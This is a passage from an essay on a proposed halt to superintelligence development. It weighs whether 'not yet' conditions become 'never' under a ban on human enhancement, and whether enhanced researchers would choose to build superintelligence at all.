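One senator means "not yet". She thinks ordinary scientists could solve alignment in about fifty years. She opposes enhancement for other reasons and doesn't expect a ban on it to delay superintelligence much.

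The other agrees with Yudkowsky that ordinary scientists will almost certainly fail. Suppose he gives them a 5 percent chance of meeting the condition this century, and enhanced scientists 50 percent. If the two chances are independent, the condition has about a 52 percent chance of being met while both groups can try, and a 5 percent chance after the ban. He can still truthfully say that he would accept superintelligence if scientists agreed it was safe. But he has knowingly voted to remove the only likely way for them to agree, so in practice his condition means "never".

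The senators signed the same text and cast the same vote, so nobody could tell them apart by their records. One would have to ask each of them how scientists could meet the condition. Joe Allen, who fears what transhumanists will do to human nature, might answer that he doesn't want scientists to meet it. A person can honestly sign a call for a prohibition because they want the prohibition, even if they hope the condition for lifting it is never met.

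If bioconservatives persuade most voters that superintelligence would always be wrong, the condition is not met, but it has served its purpose of letting the public refuse consent. A ban on enhancement research, by contrast, could keep the scientific question from ever reaching the public.

Yudkowsky and Soares have offered to postpone the argument about enhancement. If they later lost it, they could end up in the second senator's position against their will. Unless one of the other paths they want explored worked out, there would be no way to end the halt they had helped create that they trusted.

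### If enhanced people decided not to build

Enhancement could succeed completely and still not lead to superintelligence. One LessWrong commenter thought that a single person whose intelligence was near Benson-Tilsen's target would probably be enough to put humanity on a good path. The commenter didn't expect such a person to want to build a superintelligence directly, and thought they would more likely look for a way to make civilisation resemble dath ilan, a world in Yudkowsky's fiction whose people are much better at reasoning and cooperating.

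Enhanced researchers might refuse to build superintelligence for several reasons. They might discover that alignment is impossible, as Roman Yampolskiy already believes. They might find a method that works but carries a risk they consider too high. Or they might prefer that people keep making themselves more intelligent, carefully and deliberately, an option that one reader of Joe Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research thought Carlsmith had overlooked.

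Successful enhancement would raise the standard of safety that a superintelligence had to meet, because people who could achieve more on their own would have less to gain from building one. Suppose that extinction has a value of 0, the best future with a safe superintelligence has a value of 100, and enhanced people could reach 90 without one. Building one would then be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were below 10 percent. If they could reach 99 without it, the risk would have to be below 1 percent.

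By contrast, someone who thinks enhanced people could reach only 10 should accept a risk of up to 90 percent if the only alternative to building now were never building. They would still do better to wait if waiting made the launch safer. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably think the gap is wide, since they would regard it as a tragedy if nobody ever created smarter-than-human minds.

Other people would have trouble judging the enhanced researchers' advice. Enhanced people would be the most capable beings on Earth until someone built a superintelligence, so they might persuade themselves that one would be too dangerous. They might instead be drawn to the glory of building it. A government could ask several groups in different countries to study the question separately, which would at least expose disagreements. If the researchers had a mathematical proof that alignment was impossible, computers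 could check its logic.

Under MIRI's draft, enhanced researchers would have no vote. The Executive Council could ignore their warnings and ask less cautious people to build superintelligence. It could also keep the halt in place after the researchers declared the problem solved.

Saying "not yet" is compatible with enhanced people later deciding not to build superintelligence, because meeting the condition would permit them to build it but not oblige them to. One sceptical reader asked why enhanced people would pay any attention to the opinions and desires of people alive now. They might not, and supporters of enhancement can't promise that superintelligence will ever exist. The halt could become permanent if enhanced people, who would be best able to end it, chose to keep it. Torres would then get the lasting ban that Truthdig's article calls for, but through a programme that Torres regards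 as eugenics.
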